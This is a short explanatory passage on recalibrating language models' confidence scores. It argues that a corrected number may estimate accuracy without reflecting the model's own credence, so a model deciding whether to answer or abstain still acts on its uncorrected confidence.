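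The correction can also stop working when the questions change. The generalized correctness model was less reliable on new datasets than on new models, and it needed examples from a new dataset to match the calibration of a model trained on that dataset.

A recalibrated number may be a good estimate of how often the answers are right without being the model's credence. Keeling and Street stress this distinction, and cite Lin and colleagues' point that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Recalibration corrects the number using the developer's record of right and wrong answers, and leaves the model unchanged. A model that decides by itself whether to answer, abstain or ask for help will therefore still act on whatever confidence it had before the correction.
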